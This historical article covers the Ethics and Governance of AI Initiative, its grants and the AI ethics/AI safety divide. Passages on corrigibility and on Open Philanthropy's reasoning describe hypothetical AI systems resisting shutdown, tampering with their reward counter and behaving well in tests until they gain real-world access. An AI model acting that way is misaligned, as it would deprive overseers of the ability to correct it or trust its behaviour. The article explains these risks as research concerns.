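# The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and the Divide Between AI Ethics and AI Safety

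## The initiative and the two camps in 2017

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme that supported work on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) from 2017 to 2022. Its two "anchor institutions", Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran it and received most of its money. During those years, the researchers, campaigners and funders who worried about AI were separating into two camps. People in AI ethics worked mainly on bias, accountability, rights and power in systems already in use, while people in AI safety worked mainly on preventing more advanced future systems from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. The initiative's name suggests the first camp, although both camps used the word "governance", meaning the laws, standards and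 institutions that steer AI.

On 10 January 2017, the donors announced their fund and said they had committed $27 million (Omidyar Network, 2017). LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, pledged $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, pledged $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each. The Miami Foundation held the money and handled the paperwork. It already managed funds for Knight, according to Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*.

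Some accounts instead give $26 million, a figure from Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the initiative for the consultancy Caribou Digital after the Miami Foundation hired the firm in August 2021. Their breakdown matches the press release donor by donor (Omidyar's share appears under Luminate, a sister organisation), except that it omits Pallotta's $1 million, which accounts for the whole difference. They give no reason for the omission. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative also left Pallotta off the list of funders on its grant application page, so the omission is probably not a mistake, but neither list records what became of the pledge.

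An 18-member steering committee, with six voting members, formed in October 2017. It hired Tim Hwang as director to coordinate project selection and oversee the grants. Hwang had been Google's global public policy lead on AI, according to a biography from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By the time the initiative ended in 2022, it had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees.

The launch documents contain mixed hints about where the founders saw themselves. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* named two experts whom the board planned to recruit as advisers. One was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a leading organisation on the safety side. The plan does not prove that Tegmark ever influenced a grant. Knight Foundation's list of comparable efforts, however, named the White House, the research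 institute Data & Society, the industry-backed Partnership on AI, Stanford's AI100 study and AI Now, a New York research group on the social effects of AI. It included no organisation devoted to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### What each camp asks

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whose own work lies mostly on the safety side, considers the difference between the camps largely one of emphasis. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) assigns to safety the question of what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and to ethics the problems of present-day systems, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, find that the camps also diagnose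 harm differently. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that someone specified its objective badly, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that the system has absorbed old inequities and is spreading them. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, would solve the first problem but leave open the ethics camp's question of whose intentions count.

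A typical ethics problem is the pretrial risk assessment, a statistical score that helps a court decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores to help set bond amounts, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The score was based on 137 items, which did not include race. It was right 61% of the time and erred about equally often for black and white defendants, but it more often overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black people and 23.5% of white people had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black people and 47.7% of white people had been labeled lower risk.

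Northpointe, the company that sold the software, disputed the analysis. The dispute soon became teaching material. The reading list in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessments* pairs the article with Northpointe's rebuttal, whose title appeals to "predictive parity", the idea that a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 25 of 100 in another. The score flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 25 in the second, of whom 15 reoffend. A flag then means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group, which satisfies predictive parity. Yet the score has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (40%), and only 10 of the 75 in the second (13%). When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect score with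 predictive parity cannot also give both groups the same rates of wrongful flags and missed reoffenders. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters and whether a court should use such a score at all. AI ethics concentrates on these questions.

The matching example on the safety side is a highly capable system that resists correction. No one in 2017 had such a system to examine, so the case for worrying about it was a chain of reasoning. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, and a sufficiently capable system would therefore have grounds to prevent its operators from switching it off, without anyone having built in a wish to survive. The obvious remedy is to give the system some credit for accepting shutdown. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts why Nate Soares and colleagues found that this does not work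 in any simple form:

- If shutdown is worth less to the system than carrying on, the system resists the button.
- If shutdown is worth more, the system has an incentive to behave so badly that its overseers must press it.
- If the designers balance the two exactly, the system has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless they come off.

Researchers call the missing property corrigibility, meaning a system's readiness to let its overseers correct it. The two examples also rest on different kinds of evidence, thousands of court records in one case and an argument about hypothetical agents in the other. Much of the later impatience between the camps came from this difference.

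### How the camps had formed

People had treated AI safety as a distinct cause for longer than AI ethics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI and later to concentrate on its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew together ideas about these dangers. It argued that a machine far cleverer than people could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and that its makers might not get a second chance to fix a mistake. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden cautiously suggests that the publicity contributed to the later growth in research and funding. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out a technical agenda that recast the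 worry as engineering problems, such as systems that earn reward without doing the intended task or behave badly in unfamiliar conditions. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and that came to treat existential risk as a priority.

The ethics camp drew on law, social science and the part of computer science that studies fairness. Its institutions were new. The Berkman Klein Center's list of collaborators and friends includes AI Now, whose first symposium the White House and New York University hosted in July 2016, and an annual meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, gave the camp a case that anyone could understand.

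In the same year Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, published "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" in the *New York Times*. Her complaint was partly about the other camp, whose worry over superintelligence she called "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", a line that Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone later quoted. That October Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*, that fears about the future effects of AI were drawing researchers away from the risks of systems already deployed. So by the time the initiative's donors went public, at least one prominent figure in AI ethics was defining the field's task in opposition to that of AI safety.

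The later quarrel is a poor guide to 2017, because the field was looser when the initiative began than when it ended. Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the funders, told Etulain and colleagues that in 2016 the field "hadn't taken shape at all". The two main AI ethics conferences did not begin until 2018. The striking measurements of separation between the camps all came later. Roytburg and Miller, who studied 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other side. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reports that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics.

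### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People on both sides have often described the divide as one between near-term and long-term concerns. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative adopted this vocabulary. Its website described its chosen subjects as "near-term arenas" of deployment, while a project page, MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used the phrase "short- and long-term questions". Both phrases are ambiguous because the labels combine several meanings.

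*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four dimensions of the near-term/long-term distinction, each of them a spectrum. *Capabilities* is whether the research deals with current AI systems or much more advanced ones. *Impacts* is whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. *Certainty* ranges from problems that researchers understand fairly well to speculative ones. *Extremity* distinguishes people who study effects of every size from those who prioritize the very largest. The first two are rival interpretations of "near" and "long", while the other two are better understood as motives for choosing a subject.

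Writers switch between these meanings without noticing. Prunkl and Whittlestone point to a 2017 career guide in which Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already "grappling with", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. The same confusion has affected debates about AI risk. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

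Disinformation that AI systems spread or target, and that permanently weakens democracies, is harder to classify under the two labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone do not classify it, though they raise the possibility of AI threatening democracy "with long-lasting consequences". It compares with the two earlier examples roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Biased pretrial score | Disinformation that permanently weakens democracies | Advanced system that resists correction |
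|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current; more advanced systems could make it worse | Far beyond those of 2017 |
| Impacts | Immediate: jail or release | Start at once, last for generations | Distant, on the usual assumptions of 2017 |
| Certainty | High: anyone with the records can count the errors | Mixed: the false stories are on record, the permanent damage is conjecture | Low: the case rests on theory |
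| Extremity | Grave for the defendant, limited in scale | Very large, though short of extinction | As large as any |

The outer columns are the clusters people mean by "near-term" and "long-term". The middle column fits neither, because it involves present technology but its most important effects are far in the future. If self-government failed everywhere and never recovered, the result might count as an existential catastrophe under the definition above. If "permanently" were replaced with "for one election", the case would move most of the way back to the left-hand column, even though the AI involved would be the same. The placement of the pretrial score is also less certain than it looks, since Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

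They classify organisations in the same way. AI Now's research deals with the immediate impacts of current capabilities. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI works mostly on long-term impacts, but of AI at every level of capability. They describe their own work as mainly about the medium- to long-term effects of AI that exists or soon will, an area that they consider neglected and that a two-way division tends to hide.

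Häggström wants to drop "long-term" as a name for safety concerns because many leading experts now expect the decisive advances within years. This objection applies far more to the labels than to the four dimensions, because a problem can involve very advanced capabilities and still be near in time.

Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the dimensions are better for classifying research topics than for classifying people. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first will probably study fairness and social justice, whatever they think about certainty or scale, and someone who gives equal weight to future generations may study advanced AI for equally moral reasons. Two funders could therefore back the same study of disinformation, one to protect voters from being misled this year and the other to protect institutions a century from now.

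## Justice, inclusion and governance: the stated aims and the grants

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative said on its website that it wanted people to research, build and deploy automation and machine learning in ways that uphold "fairness, human autonomy, and justice". It named three domains. *AI and Justice* covered automated decisions in public administration, including the criminal courts. *Information Quality* covered the effects of machine learning on public debate, including disinformation. *Autonomy and Interaction* covered the moral intuitions people bring to machines such as self-driving cars. The word "control", a central term in AI safety, appears only once in this list, in a question about how design and interfaces shape debates over such machines.

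The MIT Media Lab listed inclusion, governance and transparency as themes that applied to all the work. Inclusion and governance had no domain of their own.

### What the three words covered

The initiative's concern with justice included the statistical fairness at issue in the dispute over Broward County's scores, but its broader subject was the state's use of software to make decisions about people. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* (2018) describes its subject as the growing use of algorithms by government institutions. The initiative also asked on its website whether "causal modeling" might change the role of automation in criminal justice, and its own researchers soon tried to answer that question.

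Inclusion meant both who shapes AI and who gains or loses from it. The Berkman Klein Center said AI systems remained "largely the province of a few large companies and powerful nations", which might deepen inequality and perpetuate bias against people whom technology already served badly. With the fund's support, the center and ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, held a three-day symposium on inclusion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2017. According to an announcement from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, the organisers had in mind the urban and rural poor, women, young people, LGBTQ people, ethnic and racial groups, and people with disabilities. About 170 people came, from more than 40 countries according to Etulain and colleagues, or "more than 20 nations" according to Berkman Klein.

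Governance was the loosest of the three aims. A Harvard page of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative described governments as "both consumer and regulator" of automated technologies. On that view, a purchasing contract can govern AI as much as a statute can. Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of Berkman Klein, told Etulain and colleagues that the work sometimes focused on "the microcosm", such as city procurement, because many policy decisions are made there without looking like policy decisions. Berkman Klein also ran a forum on privacy, cybersecurity and AI for state attorneys general, attended by representatives of 36 offices. It also advised the expert group behind the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Forty-two countries adopted the principles.

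### Where the money went

MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* described the first round of grants, in 2017, as a way to "bolster the voice of civil society". But $5.9 million of the $7.6 million, or 78%, went to the two anchor institutions, and seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million.

According to Etulain and colleagues, the initiative distributed $23,325,884 in total to 39 grantees. The anchor institutions received $14,482,436 (62%), and academic bodies as a whole received 80%. The table shows the anchors, the four outside grants that best illustrate the initiative's range, and one grant that mattered more than its size suggests.

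| Recipient | Amount | Share of total | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center | $8,314,773 | 35.6% | Research, teaching, policy advice |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | 26.4% | Research, prototypes, policy advice |
| The Markup | $750,000 | 3.2% | Starting a newsroom that investigates technology |
| Shorenstein Center, Harvard | $700,000 | 3.0% | Research on media manipulation |
| AI Now, New York University | $662,000 | 2.8% | A symposium and a method for assessing public algorithms |
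| ACLU of Massachusetts | $500,000 | 2.1% | A campaign against face surveillance |
| FAT ML conference | $166,714 | 0.7% | An annual meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency |

In addition to the amount on its first line, Harvard received about $1.3 million through the Shorenstein Center and four other programmes. Two universities therefore received roughly 68% of all the grant money.

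The selection process helps explain this. The organisers wanted what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formal procedure. Apart from the anchors' own awards, most of the money ($8.1 million in 29 grants) went to organisations that the director and the anchor institutions found through their networks. Only seven grants, worth $750,000 in total, came from an open call, and all seven were for AI and the news.

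This was a poor way to meet the inclusion aim. Etulain and colleagues counted six grantees outside the United States, or 15%, and concluded that the initiative "could have done more". Their count appears to omit the University of Regina, in Canada, but adding it would raise the share only to 18%. The dollar amounts are worse than the headcount. The four grantees in Latin America and Asia (ITS Rio, the fact-checking outlet Chequeado, Digital Asia Hub and Tattle, an Indian fact-checking project) received $555,021 in total, or 2.4% of the money. This figure understates the international work, because the anchor institutions spent some of their own money abroad, such as on the Rio symposium. But it is a fair measure of who controlled the budget, which matters if inclusion is partly about who shapes AI.

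The outside grants leaned toward information quality. The seven news grants and those to the Shorenstein Center, Mozilla, the University of Regina, the research group CivilServant and the fact-checking company Meedan total about $2.4 million. The four outside grantees working mainly on courts and policing received about half as much. The information-quality grantees mostly treated disinformation as a present problem, although it can threaten institutions for generations. Some built fact-checking tools or trained journalists, and the Rochester Institute of Technology developed software to spot faked video and audio.

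The grants therefore fit the website's phrase "near-term arenas" better than the Media Lab's "short- and long-term questions". Nearly all dealt with systems already in use or, like self-driving cars, close to it. The clearest exceptions were two grants of about $250,000 each, for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Leverhulme grant, though, paid for work on making existing systems interpretable under European data protection law.

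The FAT ML grant probably did the most per dollar to build AI ethics as a field. It helped the organisers turn a small workshop attached to the main machine learning conferences into a separate conference, now affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery. One organiser told the evaluators that it made these topics "a legitimate area of research" in technical fields that had not taken them seriously. An organiser is not a neutral judge, but the conference has lasted. Its first meeting, in February 2018, included a paper from the anchor institutions that treated justice as much more than fair error rates.

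### A paper, two letters and a Massachusetts law

Critics and defenders of pretrial scores had mostly disagreed about how a tool should distribute its mistakes. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argued that both sides had too readily treated the score as a forecast, and asked what courts were using it for.

Most such tools rely on regression, a statistical method that selects and weights the variables that best predict an outcome. Prior arrests, for example, predict future arrests without explaining them. A judge who receives a forecast based on fixed facts such as age and criminal record learns who might be risky to release, but very little about how to reduce the risk. Detaining someone because of the forecast can increase that risk, because people in jail lose jobs and family ties. Barabas and colleagues cite research in which high bail, which often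 leads to detention, raised long-term reoffending.

Later tools added factors that a court could try to change, such as drug use or unemployment, but still selected them by correlation. The paper borrows an example to show why treating such factors can fail. Suppose that intensive policing of a neighbourhood causes both more re-arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict re-arrest, and a tool may list it as a problem to treat. Therapy that removed the resentment would not reduce the arrests, because the intensive policing would continue.

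Their alternative is to use machine learning only to suggest possible causes, and then to test remedies:

1. Researchers look for factors strongly associated with reoffending or missed court dates.
2. They form a hypothesis about a remedy, including when to offer it and for how long.
3. They assign some people to the remedy at random, and compare them with the rest. Where they cannot randomise, they compare closely matched people who happened to receive different treatment.

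A randomised trial in Philadelphia found that light community supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision by law enforcement. A score built on such evidence would guide the help a person receives, as a diagnosis does.

Barabas and colleagues acknowledge that randomised tests are rare. One large survey found them in only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice programmes. They also acknowledge the difficulty of placing vulnerable people in a control group, but point out that medicine faced the same problem and developed rules for it. A harder objection is that a judge has to decide today whether someone goes home, which seems to require a prediction. They reply that release before trial is itself an intervention, and that courts should ask which conditions would lower which risk. This answers only part of the objection, because a court with 20 places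 on a support programme and 50 candidates would still have to predict who would benefit most.

On 27 October 2017, before the paper appeared, the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill under which the state's pretrial services "shall create or choose a risk assessment tool". Less than two weeks later, *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) urged the state to study the matter first. The 11 signatories, who included the paper's five authors, wrote as individuals, though most worked on the initiative.

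The letter was milder than the paper. Its signatories accepted that the tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and might sometimes improve on existing practice. They wanted the state to validate any tool locally, to keep testing its error rates by race and gender, and to separate the different risks, since someone who may miss court because of mental illness is not someone likely to commit a violent crime. They also pointed out that the threshold for "high risk" is "a matter of policy, not math". They discussed procurement too, recalling that many of the local governments that bought electronic voting machines after the disputed 2000 election then could not get out of bad contracts.

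In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues went further and opposed any mandate to adopt the tools. A committee was then reconciling House and Senate bills that both contained provisions on the tools, Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic reported in February 2018.

The law that passed in April 2018 set up a commission to study bail, including "the potential to use risk assessment factors", but did not impose such a tool on the courts. While the commission was meeting, some of the researchers hardened their position. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle presented a statement by 27 researchers that "serious technical flaws" undermined the tools' accuracy and validity. In Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, defenders of the tools replied that the statement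 contained inaccuracies, and that the harms of ordinary courtroom practice made it worthwhile to get risk assessment right.

The defenders' argument is strongest where courts jail many people before trial, which Massachusetts courts did not. The state bail reform commission's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) noted that judges' decisions led to the detention of about 9% of defendants, and that 86% of those released had made all their court dates. The commission's members also worried about biased arrest data and secret commercial methods. Massachusetts judges may not set bail according to how dangerous a defendant seems, so they could not have used a prediction of new crimes for that purpose. The commission did not recommend the tools "at this time".

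This outcome was much closer to the letters than to the paper. The state studied the tools before deciding whether to adopt them, and declined largely because it had little need for them and the available ones were flawed. It did not adopt the view that scores should be used for diagnosis.

Etulain and colleagues report that the legislature changed the law in line with the researchers' recommendations. Their sources are the anchor institutions' own reports and an interview with Joichi Ito, a former Media Lab director who had signed the letters. The timing is consistent with the letters having influenced the legislature, but the state's highest court had also reshaped bail law in 2017, and advocacy groups, prosecutors and judges were all taking part in the debate. Nobody knows what the legislature would have done without the letters, so the evidence for their influence is correlational by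 the standards of *Interventions over Predictions*.

### How much the evaluation can support

The same difficulty affects the whole evaluation. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them the grantees' proposals and reports, and completed 30 of the 37 interviews they sought: 25 with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and two with outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, and eight replied. The initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct that theory afterwards.

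They found more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic pieces, 31% had five citations or fewer and 33% had at least 100. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing officials or companies. Ten grantees, about one in four, linked their work to a specific change in policy or industry practice. Seven, which had received 6% of the money, reported no results beyond their research or prototypes.

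"One in four" is therefore the share of grantees that claimed a link, and the evaluators had no comparison group to test the claims against. They say that most examples of informing policy were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". The true share could also be higher, because companies seldom explain why they changed a policy and some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements.

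Some of the claims are much better supported than others. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000, devised a test for bias that Amazon built into one of its machine learning products, and Amazon published an article crediting them. This is about as strong as such evidence gets, because the credit came from the organisation that changed its practice. Mozilla, by contrast, listed Twitter's ban on political advertising among the changes its fellows had contributed to, but admitted that direct attribution was difficult.

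The campaign by the ACLU of Massachusetts, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, falls between these two. The branch used its grant to hire a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, and said the extra capacity made its "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" campaign possible. Staff requested public records, sued for them, organised a student week of action and testified for a statewide moratorium on government use of the technology. Etulain and colleagues say the campaign contributed to eight local bans, although the organisation reported seven in its own survey response. They also link the campaign to a state study of tighter rules and to a unanimous Boston City Council vote in October 2021 to put surveillance technology under council oversight.

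Some of those towns might have acted anyway, and the account of how the money led to the bans comes from the grantee. But the bans and the Boston ordinance are on the public record, and the campaign had pushed for this kind of restriction. The evaluation also cites a 2018 dinner at which the anchor institutions gave Mark Zuckerberg their views on content moderation, but this is much weaker evidence.

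## How it differed from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute

AI safety funders were already making grants when the initiative's donors announced their fund. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, and the institute chose its first 37 teams that summer. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added money to those grants and made AI one of its priorities in 2016. Like the initiative, both wanted to build up a small field. They disagreed with it about which harms mattered most, and this affected whom they funded and what they thought of regulation.

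### Reasons for giving

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short investigation from 2015, described two main dangers: people might lose control of a very capable system, or they might use one as a weapon or a tool of social control. To illustrate loss of control, it borrowed a deliberately crude example from Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI causes the disaster by pursuing exactly the flawed goal that people gave it, and could do so even if it understood what they wanted.

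A year later, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, made the fuller case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay with the same main title. He judged every cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. AI scored highest on importance. Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so even a fairly unlikely catastrophe deserved attention. The cause also looked neglected, since the two best-known institutes working on it had budgets of about $1 million a year each.

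Tractability was the weak point in the case for funding AI safety, because Karnofsky had long suspected that technical work done now would be useless by the time advanced AI arrived. He changed his mind partly after conversations about specific problems. One problem concerned systems that learn by maximising a reward, such as a program that learns a video game by trying to get a high score. A far more capable system might find that it could tamper with the score counter and then avoid being switched off. It could pass every test beforehand, because it could only do this once it had enough access to the real world.

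Karnofsky thought that these risks "do not apply to today's AI systems", whereas the initiative focused mainly on existing systems. The joint proposal from Harvard and MIT, which Etulain and colleagues quote, named two problems that did not depend on forecasts. The people who designed AI had too little contact with those who understood its social and legal effects, and a small group of experts knew far more about these "black box" technologies than the many people who would have to live with them.

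Karnofsky considered harms closer to the initiative's concerns, such as lost jobs and greater inequality, but was less inclined to fund work on them because he thought they would probably develop gradually, were less extreme, and already received somewhat more attention from others. A biased pretrial score would also have ranked low by those standards, however well documented its bias was. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to extremity and less to certainty than the initiative did.

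The Future of Life Institute was harder to place on one side of the divide. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced grants for keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but also for making AI systems explain their decisions, studying the economic effects of AI and keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that the *Terminator* films distracted people from "the real issues posed by future AI". Kate Crawford would soon complain that superintelligence was itself a distraction from the real problems, those of AI "today".

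The same breadth appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles from a conference in California that January. Five deal with "longer-term issues", including existential risk and systems that improve themselves. Others cover privacy, shared prosperity and the courts. Under the principle on courts, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent person can audit. This is a much weaker demand than the one the initiative's researchers would soon make in Massachusetts. A simple published score could meet it and still produce the unequal errors that ProPublica found in Broward County, and the principle does not address whether a court should be forecasting crime at all.

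### Recipients and theories of change

The Future of Life Institute chose its grantees more openly than the initiative did. It held an open competition in which nearly 300 applicants sought about $7 million and a panel of experts chose the winners, while the initiative found most of its outside grantees through personal networks. Most of Musk's money was for technical research, with the rest for fields such as law, ethics and economics, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The initiative preferred lawyers, social scientists, journalists and campaigners.

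Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the competition after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It did not claim to know which research would prove useful, so it wanted to support a range of approaches. It also wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time. Karnofsky's plans for later grants followed the same logic. He planned to support existing safety groups, fund technical and strategic research, and create fellowships to bring in more people with technical training. Even if the early research came to nothing, a larger number of capable people would be working on the problem when it became urgent.

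The initiative had no written theory of change, but some of its grants worked in much the same way. Its support for the FAT ML conference helped make fairness a respectable subject in computer science, as the safety funders hoped to do for AI safety. Some people Etulain and colleagues interviewed also described its varied grants as a series of bets on what might work, which is close to Open Philanthropy's language.

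The funders differed more in their attitudes toward the AI industry. The initiative's leaders saw the initiative partly as a counterweight to the money and talent of the large technology companies. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers, including those in private labs, to help direct the safety work, and worried that careless warnings would turn them against the work. The Future of Life Institute was proud that research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had signed its 2015 open letter.

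They also differed on regulation. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow down useful systems or drive research abroad, and he considered funding analysis that might simply argue against it. Three years later the ACLU of Massachusetts was using the initiative's money to campaign for limits on face surveillance. Someone could consistently support both positions, since Karnofsky was worried about rules that would hold back the development of AI, while the ACLU wanted to stop public agencies from using one product.

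### Comparing the sums

The best early estimate of AI safety spending comes from a post by Sebastian Farquhar on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, written with support from the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar put spending at $6.56 million in 2016, up from $1.75 million in 2014, with about 70% of the 2016 total going to technical research. The estimate covers organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence and leaves out near-term AI policy. Some of it is guesswork, because for companies Farquhar estimated how many researchers worked on safety and assumed that each cost $300,000 a year.

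The fund's $27 million is much larger than that figure, but it was a pledge for several years, whereas Farquhar counted money in the year when people did the work. The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's first grants and the total for Open Philanthropy from Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

| Money | Amount | Period | Average per year |
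|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety spending by all organisations, on Farquhar's estimate | $6.56 million | 2016 | $6.56 million |
| The fund's pledges | $27 million | Several years | Unknown |
| The initiative's grants | $23.3 million | Five years | About $4.7 million |
| Future of Life Institute's first grants | About $7 million | Up to three years | About $2.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk | About $7.5 million | Up to October 2016 | Unknown |

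The initiative gave away an average of $4.7 million a year, about 70% of what the whole safety field had spent in 2016. Nearly all the grants began between 2017 and 2019, so it gave well above that average in its busiest years. Safety spending was also rising. Farquhar forecast $9.09 million for 2017 in one place and $10.5 million in another, and the post only partly explains the difference.

These figures don't show which camp had more money, because Farquhar's total covers a whole field, while the initiative was a single funder in another field, for which no comparable total exists. The initiative was briefly the largest of the three funders, until March 2017, when Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, more than the initiative would grant in its lifetime.

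Farquhar's post warned of a possible "funding cliff", with several safety grants due to end in 2018. It said the new fund, which it described as a "$27m center" announced by the MIT Media Lab, might help, though its plans were still unspecified. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reprinted the remark on 20 February, about six weeks after the launch. At that point, an informed observer on the safety side could still imagine that some of the money would go to safety work, but very little did.

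### Where they overlapped

The people involved knew one another, and the camps were still meeting. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the programme and attendees of the Asilomar conference, which ended on 8 January 2017, two days before the fund's launch. Reid Hoffman spoke on a panel about the economy. Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had published a critical article in *Nature* three months earlier, sat on a panel about law with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Tim Hwang, who would direct the initiative, also attended, as did Karnofsky, Farquhar and Meredith Whittaker of AI Now. Attending did not imply agreement with the hosts.

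Two of the initiative's grants, $250,000 to GovAI and $252,291 to the Leverhulme Centre, went to institutions usually associated with long-term concerns. Together they make up about 2% of its grants. Even that figure overstates its support for long-term work, since the Leverhulme grant was for work on existing systems. Adrian Weller of Cambridge, one of the researchers connected with that work, had earlier won a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

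GovAI was the clearer case. It was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which already housed an AI strategy centre that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. GovAI's best-known work from this period was a survey of American opinion by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The fund supported it jointly with Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna supported Open Philanthropy's grants.

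Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 adults in June 2018. Each person saw five challenges, picked at random from a list of 13, and judged how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for governments and companies to manage it. Because the wording of the questions was the same throughout, the answers allow a direct comparison between the concerns of the two camps. For the United States, the results fell roughly into three groups:

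- Respondents thought data privacy, AI-assisted cyber attacks, surveillance and digital manipulation the most likely to affect many people, and also rated them among the most important.
- They considered self-driving cars, value alignment, bias in hiring, an arms race with China, medical diagnosis and unemployment about 7% less likely on average, and slightly less important.
- They considered bias in criminal justice and critical failures of AI systems another 5% less likely, but about as important as the middle group.

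The remaining challenge was autonomous weapons, which respondents thought much more likely to affect people elsewhere than Americans.

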